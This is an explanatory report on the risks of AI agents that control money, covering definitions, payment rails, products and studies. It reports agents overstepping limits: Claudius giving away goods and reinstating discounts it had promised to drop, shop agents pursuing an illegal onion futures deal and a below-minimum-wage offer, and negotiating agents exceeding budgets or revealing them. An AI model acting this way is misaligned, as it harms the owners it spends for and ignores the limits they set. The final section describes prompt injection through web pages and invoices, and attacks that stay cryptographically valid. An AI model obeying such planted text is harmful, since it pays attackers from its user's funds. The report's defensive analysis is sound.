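# Risks from AI agents that control financial assets or execute transactions autonomously

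## What it means for an AI agent to control money

A financial agent is an AI system that can spend, trade or transfer money without a person approving each transaction. Most combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools for browsing websites, filling in forms and sending payments. A person gives the agent a goal and some limits in ordinary language. The agent then decides which transactions the goal requires and makes them. It might keep a kitchen stocked, rebalance a portfolio, or buy data for another task.

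Software has moved money on its own for decades. Banks pay standing orders overnight, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could follow. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI agents that trade and pay, accept that autonomous payment is old, but they see something new in combining it with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools, and natural language that attackers can exploit. An attacker could persuade an AI agent to pay the wrong person, which is impossible with a standing order.

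In September 2024, Todd Phillips wrote a brief on these agents for the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank. His examples were things people might soon do, such as asking Siri to pay a phone bill or telling Gemini to manage their investments while they travel. Two years later, large companies offer agents that shop and help people invest, though many of these products still require a person's approval before any money moves. Whether an agent needs that approval matters a good deal in deciding if it counts as a financial agent.

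### The definition, and what falls outside it

Mao and colleagues set four conditions. The software must run on one or more large language models and (1) maintain a persistent state that includes financial assets or a means of paying, (2) plan and execute transactions independently, (3) operate without human approval of each transaction, and (4) interact with outside systems such as payment networks, exchanges, blockchains and other agents. A "wallet" is ordinarily software that holds the keys or credentials needed to spend an asset. Mao and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include cryptocurrency wallets, stored-value accounts and card credentials that someone has delegated, so an agent can meet the conditions by using somebody else's card, without owning any assets itself.

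Several familiar tools each fail to meet one of the conditions. A "co-pilot", in the survey's terms, prepares a trade or purchase and waits for a person to confirm it. A "programmatic trader" needs no confirmation but follows fixed rules and has no language model. An "advisory agent" is a chatbot that makes recommendations but cannot execute transactions.

Whether a system counts as a financial agent depends mostly on condition (3), which describes a setting rather than a kind of technology. A shopping assistant that asks before every purchase is a co-pilot. If its owner lets it buy anything under $50 without asking, it becomes a financial agent, even though the model, card and websites are the same. The number of financial agents could therefore rise suddenly without anyone releasing a better model.

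The line between agents that control money and agents that don't is also less sharp than it looks. In their survey, Mao and colleagues rank agents by autonomy. A level 0 agent only advises. A level 1 agent executes types of transactions that a person has approved in advance, within strict limits, and refers exceptions to a human. A level 2 agent handles a broad range of transactions under a policy, with periodic human review. A level 3 agent runs a portfolio or an operation, and humans set only its high-level goals and constraints. A level 1 agent already makes payments that nobody approved individually, so it seems to meet all four conditions, but Mao and colleagues call it "supervised" and focus on levels 2 and 3. A wider definition that includes level 1 seems better, because an agent with a small allowance can still lose it.

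### Five questions about financial autonomy

A single scale of autonomy leaves out too much. One agent might be allowed to spend $5 however it likes, while another is allowed to move $5 million, but only between two accounts of the same company. It is not obvious which has more autonomy, and the two can go wrong in quite different ways. Five questions separate the factors that a single level combines.

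An AI agent's control over money depends partly on who holds the credentials. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) sorts the ways of connecting an agent to a blockchain into five patterns: reading data only, simulating and drafting transactions, executing them under delegated authority, signing them autonomously, and working in a group of agents. Signing matters so much because it uses a private key, a secret number that authorises payments from a blockchain account. Algithami calls the key a bearer asset, meaning that, like cash, it gives control to whoever has it. If a key leaks, nobody can revoke it the way a bank can withdraw a permission.

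An agent's control over money also depends on which actions it may take. With read-only access, it can only see balances. With broader access, it might pay people on an approved list, pay anyone, trade, or borrow. Any limit on the amount has to cover a period of time, since a cap of $50 per purchase means little for software that can make a thousand purchases in an afternoon. It matters who, if anyone, can reverse a payment. Finally, the agent might have to ask a person for approval before every payment, only above some threshold, only when something looks unusual, or never.

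The table puts these questions to four common arrangements.

| | Standing order | Robo-adviser | Shopping assistant with a stored card | Agent with its own wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the credentials | The bank | The investment firm | A payment service or the assistant's provider | The agent's own software |
| Which actions | One payment to one payee | Trades among a set of funds | Purchases from shops | Anything the key can sign |
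| Up to what amount | A fixed sum on fixed dates | The invested balance | The card's limit, or a lower cap | The whole wallet |
| Who can reverse it | The bank can stop future payments; past ones are harder | Nobody undoes a trade, but the assets stay in the client's account | The shop, or the card issuer after a dispute | Only the payee, by sending the money back |
| When the agent must ask | At set-up | At set-up, and when the client's goals change | Before each purchase, or not at all, depending on the settings | When someone funds the wallet, if then |
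| A financial agent? | No | Usually not | Only if it can buy without confirmation | Yes, if a language model runs it |

A robo-adviser's clients do not approve each trade, so it meets the condition that co-pilots fail, but it usually falls outside the definition of a financial agent because it rebalances by formula. If the firm put a language model in charge of choosing the trades, a financial agent would be running the account, though the client might see no difference on the screen. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) describes how the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026 so that customers can analyse portfolios and place trades by prompt. The assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money, and they are still co-pilots because customers must approve the trades.

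### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes for less than £90, in time for a birthday. This instruction, with its limits, is the mandate. It can be faulty from the start, because people leave things out. The buyer may not have mentioned the size, or that the colour matters more than the price.

The agent searches shops and compares offers. Pages may be out of date, and a seller or a stranger may have planted text on one of them that the agent will treat as an instruction (prompt injection). The agent then chooses what, if anything, to buy. Visa (2026) tested this step by giving 22 models from 12 laboratories 15 shopping challenges, such as buying a television or a laptop for a customer who had not spelled out every requirement. The models had to draw out the customer's needs in conversation and buy nothing if no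 product fitted. They failed 42.8% of runs overall. The best model passed 82.2% of its attempts and the worst passed 28.9%. A model also had to uncover enough information to justify its decision, so a lucky guess could fail, and the failure rate is not exactly a rate of wrong purchases. The results still show that much can go wrong before a payment system has anything to check.

An agent that fills a basket and checks out could pay the correct price for the wrong shoe size, as GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) points out. The total would not reveal the mistake.

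The next step is approval. With Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in 2026, the user has to approve each purchase separately, even after connecting the shop and saving a card. A financial agent replaces this approval with a software check against the mandate, such as whether the total is under £90 and the shop is on the list. Such a check blocks an order for ten pairs, but it blocks the wrong size only if somebody wrote the size into the rule.

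After approval, the agent needs a way to pay. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can use Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number so that Muse never receives the real one. The shop sends that number to its bank, which forwards it through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank approves or declines the payment within seconds. A stolen single-use number is of little use to a thief. Faults at this stage are more mundane, such as an agent ordering twice because a page timed out.

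Finally, the banks settle with each other, typically a day or more later, and the shoes may or may not arrive. Most faults in this process happen before the payment, which may itself be valid. The issuer can see that the card is good and that the customer has the funds, but not what the customer asked for.

### The rails, and how far a payment can come back

A payment rail is a system that carries money, and an agent's choice of rail largely determines how costly a mistake is. Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, quotes an April 2026 note from the International Monetary Fund on a problem common to all rails. An AI agent can give different answers to the same prompt, while payment systems must return the same answer every time and rely on "predictable rules, legal certainty, and clear accountability structures".

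The crudest arrangement is a shared bank login. The agent signs in with the customer's password, so it may look like the customer to the bank. It can do everything the login allows, including things the task does not require. A login provides access to an account but is not a payment rail, so whether a payment can be reversed depends on how the money is sent. JPMorgan Chase told Hong that it blocks outside agents that use customers' credentials, and that it supports data sharing through open banking providers. These providers let customers authorise access to their account data without giving the agent a password. Muse uses one of them, Plaid, to see people's balances, transactions and holdings.

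Card payments are the easiest to reverse. A cardholder can dispute a payment with the issuer, which can take the money back from the shop's bank (a chargeback). The usual grounds are that the cardholder did not make the payment, that the goods never came, or that they were not as described. None of these covers the shoes in the wrong size, because they are exactly what the agent ordered, so the buyer has to rely on the shop's returns policy. Meta and Stripe seem to have noticed this gap. Muse purchases through Link come with no-fee returns and a return guarantee on eligible items, as well as cover for lost or damaged goods.

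A bank transfer is harder to undo. On instant systems the money reaches the payee within seconds, and after that the sender's bank can generally only ask for it back, which works only if the payee agrees or the money is still there. Direct debits, where the payee collects the money, often carry stronger refund rights, but they suit regular bills better than an agent's one-off purchases.

Stablecoins, blockchain tokens that aim to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, offer the least recourse. Algithami notes that an error in an ordinary web request usually does little harm, while an error in a blockchain transaction can cause permanent loss, because no one can reverse a finalised transfer without breaking the assumptions on which the network runs. Some issuers can freeze tokens at an address, but a freeze does not return the money.

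Developers like this rail anyway, because software can use it without opening an account. Under x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started, an agent requests data from a server, and the server replies with the web's 402 "Payment Required" code, a price and payment instructions. The agent pays, repeats the request and gets the data. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and a blockchain called Tempo, adds sessions, in which the agent locks up a deposit and then signs a series of small vouchers against it, so it doesn't have to wait for the blockchain at every step. Other designs restore some recourse. ERC-8183, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, covers jobs that one agent does for another and has a third party, the evaluator, judge the work. Its proposers pointed to more than $3 million in transactions between agents on one platform with no escrow or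 verification, a figure that Mao and colleagues describe as unaudited.

### What is in use in late 2026

Muse is probably the best-known consumer product of this kind in the West. Meta launched it in the United States in September 2026 and had brought it to Britain by late November. Mark Zuckerberg said on Meta's October earnings call that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, though some of them may never have bought anything with it (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Because Muse needs approval for each purchase, it is not a financial agent under the four-part definition.

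Card networks are preparing for more agent transactions than they now handle. Visa counts nearly 50 AI partners in production and expects that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Drawing on Visa's earnings call, Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026) describes few agent transactions so far and more promise in payments between businesses. Visa and Mastercard are also working with Ant International, a payments company from the group behind Alipay, on a "know your agent" framework that would let networks, wallets and marketplaces recognise a trusted agent. Alipay reports far higher volumes in China, with more than 120 million transactions in one week for its AI Pay service, though that total does not show how many of them a person confirmed.

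Many businesses still do not give AI agents access. JPMorgan's refusal is part of a wider move among large American banks to block them (Abdullahi, 2026, *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*). Amazon has blocked Muse from its site, although Shopify has opened its Shop Pay checkout to Muse (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). Most consumers also say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

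Agents that clearly meet the definition are easier to find in cryptocurrency. OpenClaw, a framework that is free to download, lets a language model control a wallet's private keys directly, and some people have set up agents to earn their own running costs. Even in cryptocurrency, the infrastructure is new. Mao and colleagues judged that, in early 2026, the Machine Payments Protocol was the most mature of the payment protocols they examined. They found that x402 had early adopters at that time and classed several others as drafts or proposals.

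### The case for delegation

Meta says Muse can sell a car for more, lower a bill and keep working on a task after its owner closes the app. Phillips was mostly worried about these agents but still expected them to create opportunities for efficiency and growth, through investment help for households and treasury software that would let ordinary firms balance returns against the need for ready cash. Algithami suggests that agents could manage blockchain portfolios and treasuries faster and more consistently than humans can. Alexander Seipp, Scalable Capital's chief product officer, argues that AI makes investing fairer by giving ordinary investors access to information and intelligence. The consultancy McKinsey, cited by Gordon, forecasts that agents could orchestrate as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending a year by 2030.

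These are mostly forecasts and sellers' claims, and a forecast of spending doesn't measure how much the spenders benefit. They also give little support for financial autonomy in particular. In the shoe example, most of the gain comes from searching and comparing, and the buyer keeps nearly all of it while still taking a few seconds to approve the purchase. Scalable Capital's customers likewise get the analysis while approving their own trades. Removing human approval is useful when there are too many payments to approve, or too little time. An agent that buys data at a fraction of a cent per request cannot wait for a person to approve each purchase, and a firm that moves cash between accounts overnight may not want to wake someone to approve the transfers.

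## Mistakes and poor judgement when no one is attacking

An agent can lose its owner's money even when no one is trying to exploit it. It may take the wrong action, such as sending £500 instead of £50, paying a stranger with a similar name, or entering pence in a field meant for pounds. It may act correctly on a false belief, for example by paying an invoice twice because it has no record of the first payment. It may also make a valid purchase that serves the user badly, such as running shoes in the wrong size.

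Language models can take wrong actions because they make payments by generating text. The model writes a short message that names a tool and fills in fields such as payee, amount and currency, and ordinary software then executes it. The model writes by predicting what is likely to come next, which works well for copying an account number that is already on the page. If the number is missing, the model may write a plausible but invented one (a "hallucination"). It can also get units wrong. Software on the Solana blockchain counts its currency, SOL, in billionths, so an agent that fills in a raw amount has to multiply the SOL figure by a billion and may write the wrong number of zeros.

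An agent's beliefs are what its notes and recent text contain, or what it infers from them, and false ones come largely from the limits of its memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, and an agent that runs for weeks generates far more than that. Developers therefore have the agent keep notes, but anything it leaves out or records wrongly will be missing or false the next time it acts. Agents make poor purchases because users leave out most of what they want, and the agent fills the gaps with habits from its training, some of them sensible and some odd.

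Software can catch some of these failures much more easily than others. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) divides the rules for an agent into objective ones, which a program can verify, and subjective ones, which somebody has to interpret. Its example of an objective rule is never sending money to account 183509, and its example of a subjective rule is never sending money to people the user dislikes. A payment to the wrong account can break an objective rule, while a bad choice of television usually breaks only a subjective one. A payment based on a false belief may break no rule, because the payee, the amount and the permission can all be in order.

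### A shop run by Claude

Probably the best-documented case of an AI agent losing money through its own poor judgement comes from a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and the evaluation firm Andon Labs put Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of the shop for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Andon Labs had already published Vending-Bench, a simulated version of the job.

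The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had a starting balance, instructions to make a profit, and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It decided what to stock and set the prices at the till. It could also search the web, keep notes, chat with customers on Slack and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesaler.

Claudius lost money. Its net worth fell most steeply after it bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become popular with the staff, and sold them at a loss. It had quoted prices without looking up the cost. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. When one customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink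 for free.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also gave away some items, including a metal cube.

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests, and also blames weak tools and poor memory. The customers worked for an AI company and set out to make Claudius misbehave, so some of the discounts were the result of manipulation. But Claudius made other mistakes without being tricked, such as ignoring the Irn-Bru offer and quoting prices for cubes without checking what they cost.

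A December follow-up with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and more shops in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item. It also had a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links to collect payment before ordering. It had to research the price and delivery time before giving a quote. It now had few loss-making weeks. Anthropic says these compulsory checks were among the most helpful changes, although they raised prices and lengthened waits.

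The tools, the prompts and the models all changed during the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the smarter models. The customers were staff, and they were also getting tired of pressing for deals.

One addition helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, to enforce financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price instead of part of it. Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. This is a reason to doubt any safeguard in which one copy of a model approves another's spending.

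In the second phase, the agents also began pursuing deals that would have broken the law. An engineer proposed fixing a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Both agents responded enthusiastically, and Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides exchanging the difference if the market price moved. American law has banned onion futures since 1958, but neither agent checked whether the deal was legal, and Seymour cancelled it only after a colleague mentioned the ban. When a member of staff reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

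In this phase, Anthropic withheld a payment interface from Claudius so that it would always check with a human before buying anything. Claudius could lose money on its own only through low prices, refunds and gifts. The improvement in the shop's profits is therefore weak evidence about how the same model would behave with a company card.

### Lobstar Wilde's missing memory

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which was free to act on its own, gave away tokens worth about $441,000 on paper. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built it with OpenClaw. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash funded its wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, set it the goal of making $1 million, and told it to make no mistakes. He had put less effort into guardrails than into giving the agent desires and a personality.

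Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, $LOBSTAR, and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. Lobstar Wilde began sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help, often with a sarcastic remark. Then a user of the social network X asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent its entire holding of about 53 million $LOBSTAR tokens.

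At first this looked like a slip in the amount. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that the bot had sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, then worth roughly $250,000. Pash later published a technical account, which SolanaFloor summarises, and it gives a different cause:

1. The name of a tool exceeded a character limit, and the resulting error crashed the agent's session.
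2. The crash prevented the routine that saves the contents of the conversation to memory from running.
3. Pash restarted the agent. It still had the files that described its identity and its long-term notes, but it had lost the knowledge that it already owned about 52 million tokens.
4. It picked up its old routine of buying some tokens and sending them to somebody. It bought a small amount and checked its balance.
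5. It saw 52 million tokens, took them all to be the purchase it had just made, and sent them.

The agent did check its balance, but the result misled it. It would have found the mistake by comparing the balance before and after the purchase, or by reading the receipt. Considering the amounts might also have been enough, since a few hundred dollars does not buy 5% of a currency worth millions. The instruction to make no mistakes did not help, because nothing left in the agent's memory indicated that it was making one.

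The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, but the explanation comes only from Pash, and some traders wondered whether the whole thing was a publicity stunt. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Pash put it at $450,000 in the title of a post that Hua and colleagues cite. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. That amount seems closer to what the holding was worth to anyone who needed cash that day. The publicity then drove up trading in $LOBSTAR, which paid fees to the agent's wallet. By the end of the weekend the wallet reportedly held more than $300,000, but most people whose agent empties a wallet cannot expect publicity to restore their money.

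### How shopping agents choose

Poor purchases are much harder to detect than an emptied wallet, so the best evidence about them comes from experiments. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had AI agents buy from it. Each page showed eight real products from one category, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent had to pick a good one for a typical person. The team randomly shuffled the products' positions and altered their prices, ratings and labels to measure how much each changed the agent's choice.

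Some tests had a right answer because the eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper listing more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o more than 25%. Newer models did better, and failures fell markedly when the discount was 10%. A rating advantage of 0.1 stars was harder to spot. GPT-4o missed it in 71.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never missed it.

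Missing a 1% discount costs the user 1%, which hardly matters. The larger concern is what else sways the agent. To measure this, Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard model of choice, in which every listing gets a score. The score adds up contributions from the listing's position, labels, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a term for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks listing *j* is then

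P(*j*) = exp(score of *j*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all eight listings.

If a product has a 10% chance of being chosen, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop raises that chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowers the chance slightly with all three. Adding an amount *b* to a listing's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by e to the power *b*. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9, from 1:9 to 2.9:9.

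A listing's position had a large effect on the agents' choices, though it had no bearing on quality in this experiment. With Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.22 to a listing's score, and each unit of log price subtracts 1.62. A seller who moves into the top row could therefore multiply the price by e to the power 1.22/1.62, or about 2.1, and the agent would be as likely to buy as before. The figure for GPT-4.1 is nearly as high, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash the top row offsets a price rise of only 17%. A doubling is probably well outside the range of prices tested, so these figures are better read as a measure of how strongly position affects the agent's choice than as a forecast of what users will pay.

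Users can't easily correct an agent's position bias with instructions. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. Telling it to prioritise price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some of the position effect remained. The bias also persisted when agents received a plain text list instead of a web page. Its direction can change between versions of a model. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top, so a software update could change which brands an agent buys for a household.

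The study does not show that agents choose worse than their owners would, because it had no human shoppers for comparison, and people also favour items that have trust badges or appear at the top of the page. The agents also had no information about what a particular user wanted. The models date from 2025, and each generation tested made fewer errors than the last. But the high failure rate in Visa's more recent shopping test suggests that choosing well for a particular customer is still difficult.

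Sellers have an incentive to tailor product descriptions to AI buying agents. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent's model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but a few had very large ones, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover.

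### Bargaining on someone's behalf

Unlike a fixed shop price, a price that agents haggle over depends partly on whose agent is better at haggling. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested this by having nine language models negotiate with one another over real products, from electronic devices to cars and houses. The researchers gave both agents the retail price, and also gave the buying agent its user's budget and the selling agent an estimate of the wholesale cost. The agents could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds.

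Weaker models got worse deals. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. A GPT-3.5 buyer got only 3.0% off from the same seller. Overall, buyers with weak models paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with the strong one, and sellers with weak models took in 7% to 14% less. Since that drop is measured on the sale price, their profit margins must have shrunk by more. These percentages come from just 39 products that every pairing traded. Their average price was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive houses probably dominate the results.

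Some of the buying agents also exceeded their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, at 0.4%, while o3, the best negotiator, exceeded the budget in 2.7% of cases. An agent chosen for its skill at bargaining may therefore not be the best at keeping to a budget. All the violations happened when the budget was below the retail price. In some of these tests, the budget was also below the seller's cost, and the right decision was to end the negotiation without buying.

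Several models paid more than the retail price when they had a generous budget, often because the seller asked about the budget early on and the agent revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with larger budgets won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the extremes. They suggest that agents bargain less hard when they have money to spare. Part of that gap must be arithmetic, since an agent with a budget below the retail price needs a discount to close a deal within budget. Still, the overpayments are a reason not to tell a bargaining agent its spending limit. The payment system can enforce the limit instead, so the agent cannot reveal it to the seller.

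Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents in real rather than simulated sales. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled on Slack for a week, and nobody approved the deals. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then brought in their things and swapped them.

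Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer in two different runs, for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The agents chose which deals to pursue, so some of the advantage may come from Opus finding better opportunities. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

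The people with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Of these, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance, though a sample this small could also miss a modest preference. But these participants were comparing all four sets of results, and an ordinary user would see only one.

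Project Deal also included a valid purchase that served the buyer badly. One employee came to collect a snowboard and found that it was identical to the one they already had. Claude had understood the employee's taste very well but apparently did not know what they already owned.

### What mistakes cost

For ordinary payment errors, the expected loss is easy to write down:

expected loss = number of payments × error rate × average amount × share not recovered.

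A small firm's agent might make 600 payments of £400 each month. If 0.2% of them went wrong, that would be an average of 1.2 wrong payments a month, worth £480. If the firm recovered 80% of that money, it would lose £96 a month. The error and recovery rates are invented for this example, and nobody seems to have published good figures for either. But if they are roughly right, many firms would happily pay £96 a month to avoid handling the payments themselves. If the payment system made recovery impossible, the firm would lose the full £480.

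The calculation treats payment errors as independent, but a single software fault can affect many payments. The average therefore doesn't show how large one loss could be. If a supplier's bank details are wrong in the agent's notes, every payment to that supplier will go astray until somebody notices. If a fault of this kind affected all 20 of the firm's daily payments for two days, 40 payments worth £16,000 would go astray. Even if the firm recovered its usual 80%, it would lose £3,200, as much as it expected to lose in nearly three years.

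An agent that makes 40 wrong payments in one burst every 33 months has the same average error rate as one that steadily makes about 1.2 a month. A firm could test the first agent for a year, see no errors, and conclude that it was safe.

The formula also leaves out bad bargains, because nobody records them as errors. This firm's agent spends £240,000 a month. If all of that were open to negotiation and a weak model overpaid by 2%, as some did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the firm would lose £4,800 a month, fifty times the expected cost of its payment errors. The real figure would be lower, because much business spending is on fixed bills. Even so, a firm that counted only its misdirected payments could miss a larger loss from overpaying.

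Repeated faults are older than language models. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders triggered old code that the firm had stopped using years before. This code no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight's staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. The firm lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order.

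No language model agent that reads web pages will come close to the speed of Knight's system, which made well over a thousand trades a second. A model might also be better at stopping, because it can recognise that an order looks absurd, which Knight's old code could not do.

Language-model agents mostly add a wider range of faults that are harder to reproduce and fix. Knight's system could only trade shares, whereas an agent with a wallet and a web browser can invent a bank account, agree to an illegal onion contract or forget that it has a lot of money. Engineers could trace Knight's loss to particular code on a particular server and remove it. A language model's answers vary, so a fault may not show up in testing, and a correction may not last, as happened with Claudius and its discount codes. Many customers may also use the same model and could encounter the same fault at once.

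The people in charge also differ in how closely they watch. Knight had engineers watching its systems and still took 45 minutes to stop the orders. Anybody can download OpenClaw and give it a wallet, and most owners will check the account only when they happen to think of it. In the small-firm example, each day the fault goes unnoticed costs another £8,000, before any money is recovered.

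## Manipulation of agents by people and other agents

Manipulating a financial agent means getting it to use its real authority for someone else's ends. Anthropic staff did this on a small scale when they talked Claudius into giving discounts. Because the agent is allowed to make the payment, the card, key and signature are genuine, and the payment system has no obvious reason to reject it.

Stealing an agent's credentials differs from manipulating the agent, because a thief with a copied private key can empty a wallet without interacting with the agent. Algithami lists prompt injection and key compromise as separate risks. Moving the money to a new key stops the thief, but it doesn't stop other people from manipulating the agent into paying them.

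An attacker who breaks into an agent's control panel and types orders where the owner does not need to manipulate the model, even though the money still leaves through the agent. A useful test for manipulation is whether a model with perfect judgement would have refused the request. Such a model could refuse a stranger's request on social media, but an order sent through the owner's channel would look like an order from the owner.

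The line between manipulation and advertising is harder to draw. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite a product description without inventing features, the new text swayed the buying agent but still described the product. An invented award, or a hidden order to choose a certain shop, gives the agent no true information relevant to what its user wants. A seller who pays for the top row because agents favour it falls in between. Sellers have long paid for shelves at eye level, so this is probably best called advertising, even though it can cost the user as much as a lie would.

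### Why a web page can give orders

Ordinary banking software keeps commands and data apart, so it will not execute words entered in the field for a payee's name. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's rules, the owner's request, the web page and the agent's notes as one sequence of text, and predicts what should come next from the whole sequence. Training makes it tend to give some parts more weight than others, but does not prevent the rest from affecting its output. The model may therefore follow an instruction written on a web page, which makes prompt injection possible.

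Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, put this formally. At each step the agent has a context

*c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*),

where *p* is what users ask, *d* is outside data such as web pages, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h* is the history of past interactions. The model turns *c* into a probability for each action it could take. An attacker adds some text to one of the four parts, in order to raise the probability of a particular action, such as a transfer to the attacker's wallet. For an agent that browses the web, anyone who can publish a page can write to *d*.

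Patlan and colleagues studied ElizaOS, a free framework for building cryptocurrency agents, which hides private keys from the model so that it cannot leak them. The model still decides when to call the tool that sends money, so an attacker who manipulates the model can steal the money without seeing the keys.

### Planted instructions

Attackers already plant text on real websites to redirect AI agents, a technique called prompt injection. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Automatic filters marked about 1.1 million pages as suspicious, and three AI models then judged that 58,036 of these really tried to redirect an agent. Common tactics included fake policy updates, fake verification requests and text that tried to override the user's preferences. Because the filters selected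 the pages, these numbers do not measure how common injections are on the web as a whole. Many of the injections had nothing to do with payments.

An injection is more dangerous when the user leaves more decisions to the agent. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested this in a mock online shop, with agents running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some user requests gave the agent latitude, for instance by telling it to buy whatever the reviews recommended, or to use its judgement because the user was in a hurry. Removing either kind of latitude from the request lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 17 percentage points. An agent told to buy something good can serve the attacker while apparently doing its job, whereas one told to buy a specific product would have to disobey its user.

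Secure payment technology does not stop an attacker from manipulating an agent before it places an order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digital signatures to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested attacks on a shopping system that uses this protocol. The attackers' chosen product never came first in the agent's ranking without an attack, but it came first in all ten trials with a prompt injection, and every transaction remained cryptographically valid. In two of ten further trials, which targeted stored credentials, the agent exposed data from another account. The trials were few and covered a single system, but the main result is unsurprising, because a signature can prove that nobody altered the order after the agent made it, not that the agent was free from manipulation beforehand. An invoice with hidden text that changes the supplier's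 bank details would work in the same way.

### False memories

The AI agent Lobstar Wilde gave away a large sum because it was missing a memory. A false memory could be worse, because an attacker can choose what it contains.

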